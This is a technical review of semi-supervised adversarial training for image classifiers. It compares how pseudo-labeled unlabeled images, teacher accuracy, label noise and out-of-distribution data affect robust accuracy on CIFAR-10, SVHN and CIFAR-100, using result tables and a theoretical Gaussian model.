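| Adversarial training | WRN-28-10 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50.80% | 58.41% | 7.61 |
| TRADES | WRN-28-10 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 51.91% | 59.45% | 7.54 |
| MART | WRN-28-10 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 51.93% | 58.25% | 6.32 |
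| Refined TRADES | WRN-70-16 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.20% | 65.88% | 8.68 |
| Refined TRADES | WRN-70-16 | CIFAR-10, l2 limit of 128/255 | 74.50% | 80.53% | 6.03 |
| Refined TRADES | WRN-70-16 | CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 30.03% | 36.88% | 6.85 |

The WRN-28-10 results use AutoAttack's PGD variants combined with MultiTargeted, and the WRN-70-16 results use AutoAttack itself. MART is a loss that treats misclassified images differently from correctly classified ones.

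The gain of 7.61 points for plain adversarial training is far larger than the variation between repeated runs. Some of it could still come from the training schedule, because the network with extra images used larger batches and went through twice as many images in total. Other runs in the same study suggest that the schedule matters little. The gain was 6.57 points when both networks went through the same number of images, and 6.73 points when the network without extra images had its best batch size. Training that network for longer made it worse. The extra images themselves thus add roughly 6.5 to 7.5 points for this network.

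The refined method modifies TRADES by testing a running average of the network's weights instead of the final weights, and by replacing the usual ReLU activation with SiLU, a smoother function. The two WRN-70-16 networks for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 also differed in their learning-rate schedules, and the one with extra images used the rebuilt version of the 500K set. With the original set, the network with extra images scored 65.06% under the combined attacks, compared with 57.14% for the one without, a gain of 7.92 points that is close to the small network's gain.

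The same experiments show where most of the progress after 2019 came from. Carmon and colleagues' student model scored 59.53% under AutoAttack. A network of the same size with the refined training scored 62.80%, and the larger WRN-70-16 scored 65.88%. About half of the 6.35-point improvement therefore came from better training, presumably including the rebuilt images, and about half from the larger network.

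### Why larger networks help

A robust network has to predict the right class everywhere within the perturbation limit around an image, which takes a more complicated function than classifying the image alone. With only 50,000 training images, the network overfits. When Uesato and colleagues added their unlabeled images, it underfit instead, with low robust accuracy even on the training set. More data can't fix underfitting, so they kept the 200,000 extra images and increased the network's capacity by making it deeper. Robust accuracy under the MultiTargeted attack rose from 53.35% with 34 layers to 55.04% with 70 and 56.30% with 106.

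Uesato and colleagues did not train the deeper networks without the extra images, so this experiment doesn't establish that the images made depth useful. Gowal and colleagues ran that control, training Wide ResNets of 12 sizes, from WRN-28-10 to WRN-46-20, with and without the 500K set. The images raised every network's robust accuracy by between 7.3 and 8.5 points. Going from the smallest network to the largest raised it by 2.44 points without the images and by 2.73 points with them.

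In this range, data and network size contribute almost independently. Half a million extra images added an average of about 7.5 points for networks with a width multiplier of 10 and about 8 points for wider ones, so extra capacity only slightly increases the benefit of the data. A WRN-28-10 gets most of that benefit, but the highest scores require a larger network. Depth was a better use of computation than width. A WRN-46-15 took about as long to train as a WRN-28-20 and was more robust, by 0.96 points without the extra images and 0.66 with them.

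### Unlabeled images compared with labeled ones

The SVHN experiments can measure how much robustness is lost without true labels, because the extra images there have them. Uesato and colleagues' experiments with few labels can also measure this loss. The CIFAR-10 experiments with the 500K set can't, because those images have no true labels.

| Experiment | Labeled images only | With pseudo-labeled images | With true labels for the same images | Share of the gain |
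|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues, SVHN, 73,000 labels | 75.3% | 86.0% | 86.4% | 96% |
| Uesato and colleagues, CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | 32.5% | 54.1% | 55.5% | 94% |
| Uesato and colleagues, SVHN, 1,000 labels | 66.0% | 84.4% | 86.2% | 91% |

The limit on how much an attack could change each pixel was 8/255 on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, it was 4/255 in Carmon and colleagues' experiment and 0.01, or about 2.5/255, in Uesato and colleagues' experiment. The share of the gain is the fraction of the improvement from true labels that the network achieved without them. Uesato and colleagues put this share at about 98% on both of their datasets, but that figure appears to be the ratio of accuracy without the true labels to accuracy with them, such as 54.1 to 55.5. Measured as gains over the starting accuracy, the shares are 94% and 91%.

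Carmon and colleagues' SVHN teacher was 96.6% accurate on the test set and mislabeled only 1.6% of the extra images, which are easier than the test images. True labels improved robustness only slightly more than these pseudo-labels did, but they were much better for ordinary training. There, the extra images raised clean accuracy from 96.6% to 98.2% with true labels but only to 97.1% with pseudo-labels, less than a third of the gain. This suggests that the low error rate alone doesn't explain why the pseudo-labels worked so well for robustness, and it supports the argument that robustness depends mainly on stable predictions.

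The size of the SVHN gain is less certain than the comparison between true labels and pseudo-labels. All the SVHN networks trained for 98,000 updates, which is about 170 passes through the 73,000 labeled images but only about 21 through the full set. Robust overfitting may therefore have weakened the network trained only on the labeled images. Carmon and colleagues also found adversarial training on SVHN unreliable at 8/255, where even an attack with 1,000 steps was still finding new perturbations. At 4/255, 100 steps seemed to be enough.

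The table shows the scores Uesato and colleagues measured with their weakest, 20-step attack. These scores are likely to be several points too high, presumably by about the same amount for true labels and pseudo-labels. They found similar gains in short experiments with an l2 limit, again with 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels. At a limit of 0.87, unlabeled images raised robust accuracy from 32.7% to 55.2%, slightly more than the 53.9% with true labels. At 0.435, they raised it from 47.3% to 66.3%, compared with 70.3% with true labels.

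### Certified gains

Carmon and colleagues' noise-trained version of RST gives the most reliable evidence that the extra images help, because stronger attacks can't lower a certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10, its certified accuracy was 3 to 5 points higher, depending on the l2 distance, than that of the same network trained the same way without those images.

Certified accuracy rose from 58.6% to 63.8% at an l2 distance of 0.435, which covers every perturbation within an l-infinity limit of 2/255. Clean accuracy rose from 77.9% to 80.7%. The best earlier method, an ensemble by Wong and colleagues, reached 63.6% certified accuracy at the same l-infinity limit, but its clean accuracy was only 64.1%.

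Carmon and colleagues also report a ten-point improvement over the best earlier certified accuracies for l2 perturbations. Only 3 to 5 of those points come from the unlabeled images. The rest come from a larger network, a better training schedule and a different loss, all of which help even when the network is trained without extra images.

On SVHN, they again compared hidden labels with true ones:

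| Certified l2 distance | 73,000 labeled images | With pseudo-labeled images | With true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.1% | 93.2% | 93.6% |
| 0.22 | 80.2% | 84.5% | 84.9% |
| 0.435 | 65.0% | 69.7% | 70.0% |
| 0.555 | 55.0% | 59.5% | 59.8% |

Using true labels instead of pseudo-labels improved results by at most 0.4 points here. The certified guarantees cover much smaller perturbations than the attacks use. A perturbation within the l-infinity limit of 8/255 can have an l2 length of up to 1.74 on these images. With 10,000 noisy copies at this noise level, the largest l2 distance that can be certified is about 0.8, even if the network classifies every copy the same way.

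### Robust overfitting and data augmentation

The extra images help partly by preventing robust overfitting. When Carmon and colleagues trained with their own settings but without extra images, robust accuracy fell towards the end of training while clean accuracy kept rising slowly. The final network scored 50.8% under their tuned PGD attack. They saw no such decline with the 500K set, so they could use the weights from the end of training. However, the images may only postpone the overfitting, since Gowal and colleagues' longest run with them gave lower robust accuracy than a run half as long.

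Early stopping provides some of this benefit without extra images: the student leads the overfitted network by 11.7 points but the early-stopped one by only 8.4. The noise-trained networks did not overfit even without extra images, yet they still gained 3 to 5 points from them, so the images must do more than prevent overfitting.

Data augmentation is an easier way to get more varied training images. Carmon and colleagues tried two popular methods: Cutout, which hides a random square of each image, and AutoAugment, which applies combinations of distortions and colour changes that an automatic search found to work well. Under the tuned PGD attack, a network trained with only the usual crops and flips had 47.5% accuracy. Cutout raised this to 51.2%, while AutoAugment left it at 47.4%. Both were below the TRADES model's 55.4% and the student's 62.5%. In the noise-trained networks, augmentation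 made practically no difference.

In ordinary training, by contrast, AutoAugment helps more than the 500K set. It raises the clean accuracy of a WRN-28-10 from 96.0% to 97.4%, while the 500K set raises it only to 96.4%. AutoAugment may help less in adversarial training because distorted copies of the same 50,000 images contain too few new objects and backgrounds to make the network's predictions stable on unfamiliar pictures. Another possible reason is that the search behind AutoAugment optimised clean accuracy.

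Gowal and colleagues repeated the AutoAugment test with early stopping, so overfitting could not hide a benefit. Robust accuracy was 50.37% with AutoAugment and 50.80% with crops and flips. Adding AutoAugment to the extra images lowered robust accuracy from 58.41% to 56.57%. Two similar methods, RandAugment and AugMix, also reduced it with and without the extra images. These results do not cover every kind of augmentation. The example network on the RobustBench website, from 2021, combines extra images with CutMix, which pastes a patch of one training image into another.

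### Where the results stand now

Carmon and colleagues' student has a robust accuracy of 59.53%, which is now about six points above the 53.44% average of the 98 CIFAR-10 models that Bunzel reviewed and almost 16 points below the leader, a WRN-94-16 called MeanSparse. The networks near the top use images from generative models instead of 80M-TI. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports a robust accuracy of 70.69% for one of them, a WRN-70-16 that Wang and colleagues published in 2023. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks that model fifth and a different WRN-94-16, by Bartoldson and colleagues, first. Size alone doesn't explain the high ranks, since a WRN-28-10, the same architecture as the 2019 student, ranks ninth.

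Generated images still need labels. *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction* treats them as unlabeled data, which a teacher pseudo-labels before the student's adversarial training. A class-conditional generator avoids this step because it makes each image for a chosen class, which serves as the label, though the image may not match it. Generated images were not clearly better than real ones at first. The same paper cites a robust accuracy of around 65% for a WRN-70-16 trained with 100 million generated images, about what Gowal and colleagues had reached in 2020 with the same architecture and half a million real images. The main advantage of generated images is that a generator can keep producing more of a given class, such as frogs, after 80M-TI has run out.

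## Teacher accuracy and wrong pseudo-labels

How accurate the teacher must be depends on how the student uses the pseudo-labels. Uesato and colleagues argued that labels matter for only one of two kinds of error, and that this kind is the smaller one on CIFAR-10. Their experiments mostly support this, but later work with fewer labels or more classes found that a weak teacher can greatly harm the student's performance.

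### Two kinds of error

The robust error is the sum of ordinary mistakes on clean images and failures of stability on images that the network otherwise classifies correctly:

$$R_{\text{robust}}(f) = \mathbb P\big[f(x)\ne y\big] + \mathbb P\big[f(x)=y \text{ and } \exists\,x' \text{ within the limit}: f(x')\ne f(x)\big]$$

Uesato and colleagues call the first part the classification loss and the second the smoothness loss. Their smoothness loss also counts unstable images whose clean prediction was wrong, so the sum is only an upper limit on the robust error, as in Zhai and colleagues' bound. However, estimating the smoothness loss requires only unlabeled images.

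Suppose the teacher labels a picture of a truck "car". Under UAT-FT, the student trains to classify every perturbed version of the picture as "car". This teaches it something false about trucks, but also to give the same label to an image and its perturbed versions. If that stability carries over to new images, the mislabeled picture is still useful. Perturbations caused far more of the test errors in Mądry and colleagues' network than ordinary mistakes did, so Uesato and colleagues expected wrong labels to have little effect on robust accuracy.

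The argument has a limit, because stability does not help on images that the network misclassifies, and a poor teacher can cause the student to misclassify many clean images. Yang, Kong and Kim (2023), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Low-Label Regime via Adaptively Weighted Regularization*, account for this with a tighter bound that weights each unstable image by the probability that the network's prediction on the clean image is right. They estimate this probability with the teacher.

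### Deliberately wrong labels

To test their prediction, Uesato and colleagues set aside 10,000 CIFAR-10 training images for validation and split the other 40,000 in half. The teacher trained on images from one half. The student trained on the other half, with true labels for 4,000 images and pseudo-labels for 16,000. The runs differed only in the quality of the pseudo-labels.

They produced wrong labels in two ways. In one series of experiments, they trained teachers on sets of 20,000 images down to 500, which gave error rates from 7% to 48%. In the other, they replaced a chosen share of the labels with random wrong ones. They trained the students with UAT-FT and tested them with the 20-step gradient-sign attack.

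| | Random wrong labels | Mistakes of weaker teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy roughly flat | From 1% to 20% wrong | From 7% to 23% wrong |
| Highest share of wrong labels | About 50% | 48% |
| Lead over the best network without unlabeled images, at the highest share | 8.0 points | 6.3 points |

Even when half the pseudo-labels were random errors, robust accuracy fell by less than ten points. These errors would not affect UAT-OT, since it does not use pseudo-labels.

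Ordinary training was much more sensitive to the teacher's mistakes. When Uesato and colleagues trained students on the same kind of pseudo-labels without adversarial attacks, clean accuracy fell by 0.78 points for each additional point of teacher error. At that rate, raising teacher error from 7% to 48% would lower clean accuracy by about 32 points. They had expected a nearly one-to-one relationship, because a student that sees enough pseudo-labeled images should copy its teacher. The 4,000 true labels probably explain part of why the drop was smaller.

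Those true labels also make the share of wrong labels in the student's training set smaller than the teacher's error rate. A teacher with a 48% error rate mislabels 7,680 of the 16,000 images, which is 38% of the training set. With a 23% error rate, the share is only 18%. The fall of up to ten points is also large compared with the benefit of the unlabeled images. If random errors took away nearly ten points and left a lead of eight, they removed about half of the potential benefit.

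Uesato and colleagues take the results as evidence that pseudo-labeled images work mainly through the smoothness loss. Another explanation also fits the series with weaker teachers. The images a student classifies correctly under attack are presumably the easy ones, and a teacher that is wrong 23% of the time is probably wrong mostly on hard images. The student would have misclassified many of those under attack anyway. This does not explain why the student tolerates random errors, which affect easy and hard images equally, but ordinary training tolerates them too.

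### Random and systematic mistakes

Suppose someone replaces half of all labels at random in a task with ten classes. About 50% of the truck pictures then still have the label "truck", and each of the nine wrong classes gets about 5.6%. Nothing in the pictures shows which labels are wrong, so the best the network can do is to give every truck a 50% chance of being a truck. This is still its top prediction. With K classes and a share η of random errors, the true class stays the most common label as long as

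$$1-\eta > \frac{\eta}{K-1}, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \eta < 1-\frac1K$$

For ten classes, the limit is 90%. A real network with limited data will do worse than this, partly because it can memorise individual wrong labels.

*Can VLM Pseudo-Labels Train a Time-Series QA Model That Outperforms the VLM?* (2025) summarises earlier work on how networks learn despite wrong labels during ordinary training. The gradients from random wrong labels largely cancel within a batch, while those from correct labels add up. In one set of experiments, image classifiers stayed above 90% accuracy after researchers added 100 times as much wrongly labeled data as the original dataset contained. Networks learn from the correct majority first and start to fit the wrong labels only once they have little left to learn from the correct ones. Whether they eventually overfit depends on whether the wrong labels are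 consistently related to the inputs.

A teacher's mistakes are related to what is in the image, unlike the nearly random mistakes in the Gaussian model. If the teacher labels nearly all small pickup trucks "car", the gradients from these images add up instead of cancelling, and more unlabeled pickups reinforce the mistake. At the same overall error rate, systematic mistakes can therefore leave a student wrong about whole groups of images, while random ones mostly make it less certain.

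In adversarial training, the two kinds of mistake had more similar effects, with leads of 8.0 and 6.3 points at the highest noise level. This is the best evidence for the smoothness explanation. A pickup consistently mislabeled as a car is a bad example of a car, but the model can learn to ignore perturbations from it as well as from any other image.

### How few labels are enough

In practice, teachers are usually inaccurate because there are too few labels. Carmon and colleagues repeated their main experiment with 2,000, 4,000, 8,000, 16,000 and 32,000 labeled CIFAR-10 images, each time training a new teacher on the labeled images alone. They added the remaining CIFAR-10 images, without their labels, to the 500K set, so the student always had 550,000 images.

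With 8,000 labels, the student was about as robust as the published TRADES model, which used all 50,000. It was about two points worse with 2,000 labels, so it must have scored around 53% under the tuned PGD attack. The noise-trained student also matched the certified accuracy of the fully supervised network with 8,000 labels. However, these students had half a million extra images that the supervised networks lacked, and the classifier that selected those images was trained on every CIFAR-10 label.

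The batch composition may also have helped, since Carmon and colleagues' recipe fills half of each batch with labeled images. With 2,000 labels, the student would see each labeled image about 2,500 times, and half of its training signal would come from true labels regardless of the teacher's accuracy.

Uesato and colleagues tried smaller numbers without using any web images. Their UAT++ networks reached these robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 under the 20-step attack:

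| Labeled images | Unlabeled images added | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Yes | 47.7% |
| 2,000 | Yes | 51.9% |
| 4,000 | Yes | 54.1% |
| 36,000 | No | 55.5% |
| 4,000 | No | 32.5% |

Training on 1,000 labels plus the unlabeled images gave 15 points more robust accuracy than training on 4,000 labels alone. With the unlabeled images, robust accuracy fell faster as labels became scarcer, dropping 2.2 points from 4,000 labels to 2,000 and another 4.2 points from 2,000 to 1,000.

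### Students that outperform their teachers

In Carmon and colleagues' experiment with few labels, the student's clean accuracy was slightly higher than its teacher's. With all 50,000 labels, the student scored 89.7%, well below the teacher's 96.0%.

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, so something must have outweighed that effect when labels were scarce. A teacher trained on 2,000 images overfits to quirks of that sample, so some of its mistakes are close to random. The student trains on hundreds of thousands of other images and can average these mistakes out. Training on perturbed images may also help directly, as in virtual adversarial training, which raises clean accuracy when there are few labels. A teacher with 96% accuracy makes few such mistakes for the student to correct, so the loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training is larger than the gain.

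Uesato and colleagues measured a slope of −0.78 in ordinary training, which shows a similar pattern. As the teachers got worse, their students got worse more slowly, so the students of the weakest teachers did best relative to their teachers.

### The argument that label quality is the bottleneck

A few months after the first papers on robust self-training, Zhang, Han and colleagues reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in *Where is the Bottleneck of Adversarial Learning with Unlabeled Data?* (November 2019). They argued that poor pseudo-labels were the main obstacle to further progress, and that their effect worsens as the number of unlabeled images grows.

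In their first experiment, they kept the true labels of 4,000 CIFAR-10 images and treated up to 46,000 others as unlabeled. They varied the number of unlabeled images and the share of correct pseudo-labels, and for each combination they trained a small network, a ResNet10, with plain adversarial training and with TRADES. Clean and robust accuracy both rose clearly as the pseudo-labels became more accurate. Adding images helped when their pseudo-labels were good but could hurt when they were bad.

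Zhang and colleagues then built a better teacher. They point out that the usual teacher learns only from the labeled images, although the unlabeled ones also contain information about where the classes lie. The simplest way to use that information is ordinary self-training, in which the teacher adds its own confident predictions to its training set and keeps training. This improved the pseudo-labels, but when a confident prediction is wrong, further training on it reinforces the error.

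Two networks can correct each other as long as they make different mistakes. In co-training, both learn from the labeled images in different orders, and a penalty pushes them to agree on the unlabeled ones. If one network classifies a truck as a car and the other classifies it as a truck with high confidence, the penalty pulls the first towards the right answer. But over time the penalty made the two networks nearly identical, and after about 350 passes through the data they could no longer correct each other.

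To keep the two networks different, Zhang and colleagues trained each one on adversarial examples made to fool the other, so each learned to classify images that the other was weak on. After 600 passes, either network could serve as the teacher, and a third network was trained adversarially on its labels. The researchers called this procedure robust co-training. Like robust self-training, it uses a separate teacher and student, but it trains the teacher differently.

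| | Correct labels on CIFAR-10, 4,000 true labels | Correct labels on SVHN, 1,000 true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Standard teacher | About 73% | About 82% |
| Co-trained teacher | 80% to 90% | 89% to 92% |

The co-trained teacher improved as the number of unlabeled images grew, while the standard teacher did not. On both datasets, students of the co-trained teacher had higher clean accuracy than students of the standard teacher, and higher robust accuracy under PGD attacks with 5 and 20 steps. Those attacks are weak, but they were the same for both kinds of student.

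### Why the two groups disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the accuracy of the teachers each group studied. Carmon and colleagues' main teacher mislabeled 4% of the CIFAR-10 test images, while Zhang and colleagues' standard teacher mislabeled 27% of the unlabeled images. Uesato and colleagues found that robust accuracy stayed flat only up to a teacher error of 23%.

The two experiments also differ in their number of true labels, which widens this gap. Zhang and colleagues had 46,000 unlabeled images, so a 27% error rate gives about 12,400 wrong labels, or 25% of the student's training set. In the experiment of Uesato and colleagues, the flat range ended when 18% of the training set was mislabeled. A co-trained teacher with 80% accuracy reduces Zhang and colleagues' share to 18%, and one with 90% accuracy reduces it to 9%. Better labels should therefore have helped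 Zhang and colleagues, even if Uesato and colleagues were right about their own setting.

Teacher accuracy is probably not the whole explanation, because pseudo-labels matter more when the loss gives less weight to stability. In their main CIFAR-10 experiment, Uesato and colleagues also had 4,000 labels and tens of thousands of unlabeled images, yet UAT++ came within 1.4 points of training with true labels. Its loss includes a label-free stability term with a weight of 5. Zhang and colleagues' plain adversarial training has no such term, and they gave the one in TRADES a weight of 1, compared with 6 in Carmon and colleagues' recipe. In the example where the student gives the truck a 70% chance on the clean picture and 40% on the perturbed one, stability makes up three quarters of the loss at a weight of 6 but only a third at a weight of 1.

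By the end of training, UAT-FT, which has no separate stability term, had nearly 100% robust accuracy on its training images, so it had also memorised wrong labels. UAT++ stayed below 80%.

Uesato and colleagues mostly asked whether training on unlabeled images with poor pseudo-labels is better than leaving those images out, while Zhang and colleagues asked whether more accurate pseudo-labels improve on poor ones. Both can be true. Better labels can add little when the teacher is 96% accurate, as the SVHN comparison with true labels suggests, but they can add a lot when it is 73% accurate.

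### Very few labels and many classes

Later work shows how quickly the original methods fail outside the conditions that suit them. *Revisiting Semi-supervised Adversarial Robustness via Noise-aware Online Robust Distillation* (Wu, Su and colleagues, 2024) compares methods on CIFAR-10 using a ResNet-18 and AutoAttack, a much stronger test than the earlier low-label studies used. One of the methods, ACL, starts from a network that has already learned robust features without labels.

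| Share of CIFAR-10 labels | UAT++, clean | UAT++, AutoAttack | ACL, clean | ACL, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 24.87% | 11.25% | 48.02% | 31.04% |
| 0.2% | 31.79% | 17.93% | 68.38% | 41.89% |
| 0.5% | 41.47% | 22.29% | 71.99% | 45.26% |
| 1% | 49.75% | 27.16% | 75.45% | 46.18% |
| 5% | 70.41% | 42.69% | 77.77% | 47.11% |

UAT++ was still fairly close to ACL with 5% of the labels, but with 1% its robust accuracy was 19 points lower. A shortage of labels therefore does not have to ruin robustness. UAT++ does poorly here because it relies on a teacher trained only on a few hundred labeled images.

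Wrong pseudo-labels become a problem sooner when there are more classes. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes, and even a ResNet-18 trained on all the labels misclassifies more than 20% of the test images. Wu and colleagues report that with less than 10% of the labels, over 45% of the pseudo-labels that existing methods start from are wrong. Increasing the share of wrong pseudo-labels from 30% to about 50% reduced clean accuracy by around 30% and robust accuracy by around 20%. The 20% is presumably a relative drop, since robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 is already low.

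Clean accuracy again fell more than robust accuracy, which is consistent with Uesato and colleagues' argument. But robust accuracy still fell by a fifth, whereas they found a flat curve on CIFAR-10. The drop occurred at error rates that a CIFAR-100 teacher can easily have.

### Soft pseudo-labels

Label smoothing did not improve Gowal and colleagues' results, perhaps partly because their teachers made few mistakes. The teacher's own probabilities carry more information than uniformly smoothed labels. If the teacher gives a picture a 55% chance of being a truck and a 45% chance of being a car, a soft label keeps both probabilities, while a hard label assigns 100% to "truck".

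Yang and colleagues use soft labels of this kind. Their loss has three parts: cross-entropy on the labeled images, a penalty for differing from the teacher's probabilities on clean unlabeled images, and the weighted stability penalty from their bound. They report that soft labels were significantly better than hard ones. Their student models, trained with 8% of the CIFAR-10 labels, had clean and robust accuracy comparable to that of models trained with supervised adversarial training on all the labels.

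In Wu and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-100, the basic method with hard labels had the lowest robust accuracy. Methods that combined soft labels with adversarial pre-training were more robust but had the lowest clean accuracy when fewer than 5% of the images had labels. Soft labels are thus no cure for a bad teacher. Wu and colleagues' own target for an unlabeled image is a mixture:

$$\hat y = \lambda\,p(x) + (1-\lambda)\,y_{\text{sampled}}$$

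Here p(x) is the teacher's vector of class probabilities, and y_sampled is a hard label drawn at random from it. For the doubtful truck, the draw gives "truck" 55% of the time and "car" 45%. The hard label was meant to make the target more decisive while allowing for the teacher's mistakes. But the average target over many draws is p(x), and the cross-entropy loss is linear in its target, so the average gradient is the same as with soft labels. Any benefit from the sampling must come from the randomness it adds to training.

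### Label noise and the attack

*FrameShield* (2025) argues that attacks during training make wrong labels more harmful in video anomaly detection, the task of finding unusual events in footage. If the teacher labels a real anomaly "normal", the attack perturbs the clip to make that label less likely, so the clip looks even more anomalous. The network is then trained to classify this exaggerated anomaly as normal. According to *FrameShield*, such errors can prevent training from converging, and adversarial training on pseudo-labels alone is impractical. Its method adds artificial anomalies to the training data to reduce the problem.

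The same mechanism exists in UAT-FT. If the teacher labels a truck "car", the attack lowers the probability of "car", which may make the image slightly more truck-like, but the student is still trained to predict "car". This should affect TRADES less because its attack uses the student's own prediction, not the pseudo-label.

This mechanism cannot be very strong on CIFAR-10, since Uesato and colleagues found a high tolerance of wrong labels in an experiment that used UAT-FT. The video task differs in ways that could explain the contrast. It has only two classes, so a wrong label is always the opposite of the right one. Its loss also combines the scores of many parts of a video, and *FrameShield* attributes part of the failure to that step, which keeps selecting the mislabeled parts. For image classifiers, *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes the opposite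 finding, that adversarial training makes networks more robust to label noise. The survey also mentions a method by Zhu and colleagues that uses the number of PGD steps to separate correctly labeled examples from mislabeled ones. Presumably a mislabeled image needs fewer steps, because the network's output is already closer to another class.

Adversarial training may create label noise even when every label is true. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) points out that a perturbed image inherits the label of the clean one, although the perturbation has changed the distribution of the images and the label may no longer fit as well. The paper links this mismatch to robust overfitting and proposes a method for reducing it automatically. Wu and colleagues soften the true labels as well as the pseudo-labels for the same reason, and if they are right, even a teacher that labels every image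 correctly would not supply ideal targets.

### Choosing a better teacher

Carmon and colleagues noted in 2019 that using a teacher trained with ordinary semi-supervised learning would probably considerably improve their results with few labels, and they called those results a crude lower bound.

Yang et al. and Wu et al. later took this approach. Wu et al. use FixMatch, among other algorithms. FixMatch makes two versions of each unlabeled image, one slightly altered and one heavily distorted. If the network's prediction for the slightly altered version is confident enough, it becomes the training label for the distorted one. The teacher therefore learns from the unlabeled images before it labels them for the student.

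Wu and colleagues also keep training the teacher while the student learns, and update the labels as the teacher improves. A label that was wrong at the start can then change, which was the main advantage of online targets, but here the labels come from a standard network that is more accurate on clean images than the student. On CIFAR-10, they reached 90% of the AutoAttack accuracy of fully supervised TRADES with less than 0.1% of the labels. For the same result, they needed 2% of the labels on CIFAR-100 and 10% on TinyImageNet-200, a set of photographs in 200 classes. None of these results required adversarial pre-training, although adding it improved robustness further.

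A large pre-trained model could replace the teacher. *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction* uses CLIP's image embeddings to choose which unlabeled images to train on. The paper recommends this over training a new network for the selection, especially when that network would be too inaccurate. Clean and robust accuracy were comparable to those with a specially trained selector. CLIP did not label the images in this experiment, so the result does not show how well it would do as a teacher.

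## Unlabeled images from outside the test distribution

Unlabeled images can differ from the test images in three ways, and a pseudo-label means something different in each case.

A picture of a teapot shows none of the classes in CIFAR-10, so a pseudo-label such as "bird" only records the class that the teapot most resembles. A catalogue photograph of a truck on a white background has a correct label, "truck", but the teacher is more likely to mislabel it because pictures in that style may be rare in CIFAR-10. A collection of unlabeled images can also differ from CIFAR-10 only in its class balance. If half of the pictures show dogs, the student trains on far too many dogs, even if every pseudo-label is correct.

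Web collections usually have all three problems. The test images come from the same distribution as the labeled images. In domain adaptation, by contrast, the network has to work on the distribution of the unlabeled images.

### The cost of irrelevant images in theory

Carmon and colleagues added irrelevant images to the Gaussian model. A share α of the ñ unlabeled images is relevant and has the form yμ + z as before. The others are pure noise z, with no trace of μ. The teacher still gives each of them a pseudo-label, so the student's average becomes

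$$\hat\theta_{\text{student}} = \alpha\gamma\,\mu + \bar z$$

where γ is again the share of correct minus the share of wrong pseudo-labels, now counted only among the relevant images, and z̄ is the average of the products ỹz over all ñ images. An irrelevant image adds nothing to the signal but as much noise as any other image. The signal therefore shrinks by a factor of α, and the noise has to shrink by the same factor. Since the noise falls with the square root of the number of images, the total needed grows as 1/α²:

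$$\tilde n \ge \frac{288\, n_0\,\epsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}}{\alpha^2} \;\Rightarrow\; \mathbb E\,[\mathrm{err}_{\text{robust}}] \le 10^{-3}$$

The number of relevant images required, αñ, grows as 1/α. If half of the images are relevant, the student needs four times as many images in total, and twice as many relevant ones, as it would if all were relevant. In the earlier worked example, 62,000 relevant images with pseudo-labels gave over 99% robust accuracy. With α = 0.5, the student would need 248,000 images, of which 124,000 are relevant.

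| Relevant share α | Total images needed | Relevant images needed | Relevant images that would be as useful as a mixed set of 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1× | 1× | 500,000 |
| 90% | 1.2× | 1.1× | 405,000 |
| 80% | 1.6× | 1.25× | 320,000 |
| 50% | 4× | 2× | 125,000 |
| 20% | 25× | 5× | 20,000 |

A mixed set of 500,000 images with α = 0.5 contains 250,000 relevant images but is only as useful as 125,000 relevant images alone. Removing the irrelevant half would therefore double the set's value. By the same formula, adding a small batch of new images helps if the relevant share of the batch is more than half that of the set. For example, a 90% relevant set would benefit from a small batch that is 50% relevant, but not from one that is 40% relevant.

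Carmon and colleagues also proved that the factor 1/α² is unavoidable for this procedure. For some μ, a student trained on fewer than a constant multiple of that number of images has a robust error of about one half. Another procedure could do better, for instance by discarding the irrelevant images. The theorem also assumes that irrelevant images have no systematic connection with the classes. Carmon and colleagues note that these images may have a nonzero average, as long as it is nearly perpendicular to μ. Teapots that consistently look a little like birds would violate this condition, and their pseudo-labels would add a bias that more images could not average out.

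### Random images in the 500K set

To test the prediction on photographs, Carmon and colleagues drew 500,000 random images from 80M-TI, after removing near-copies of the CIFAR-10 test images. Very few of the random images show a CIFAR-10 class. The researchers mixed them with the 500K set in different proportions, keeping the total at 500,000, and trained a WRN-40-2 on each mixture. This network is much smaller than the main experiment's WRN-28-10. When adversarially trained without extra images, it had 81.3% clean accuracy and 52.1% robust accuracy under the tuned PGD attack.

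| Share of images from the 500K set | Adversarial training | Noise-based training with certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Almost no gain | Worse than without extra images |
| 20% | No loss | Worse than without extra images |
| 50% | Noticeable gain | Noticeable gain |
| About 80% | Close to the full gain | Close to the full gain |

The result at 80% fits the theory, which predicts only a moderate loss there. The true relevant shares are slightly lower than those in the table, because only about 90% to 95% of the 500K set is relevant.

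The 0% condition also tests the argument that unlabeled images help by teaching a network stability, which needs no labels and so might be learned from teapots as well as from trucks. Half a million random photographs barely helped adversarial training, which suggests that stability around one kind of image carries over poorly to another. The photographs' arbitrary pseudo-labels may also have cancelled out a small benefit, which the experiment can't rule out because it did not include a version without pseudo-labels.

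It is unclear why the noise-based version is more sensitive. Even relevant images improve its certified accuracy by only 3 to 5 points, so there may be less benefit to offset the harm from meaningless labels.

Because the total is fixed, the 50% mixture replaces 250,000 relevant images from the full set with random ones. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the harm comes from the random images and how much from having fewer relevant ones. Someone deciding whether to filter a collection would need to compare training on the mixture with training on its relevant half alone.

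### The right classes in another style

Uesato and colleagues also used Tiny Images as the unlabeled data in their experiment with 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels. With 32,000 Tiny Images, UAT++ reached 48.6% robust accuracy under the 20-step attack, compared with 54.1% with the same number of unlabeled CIFAR-10 images and 32.5% with no unlabeled images. The gain from Tiny Images was about three quarters of the gain from unlabeled CIFAR-10 images.

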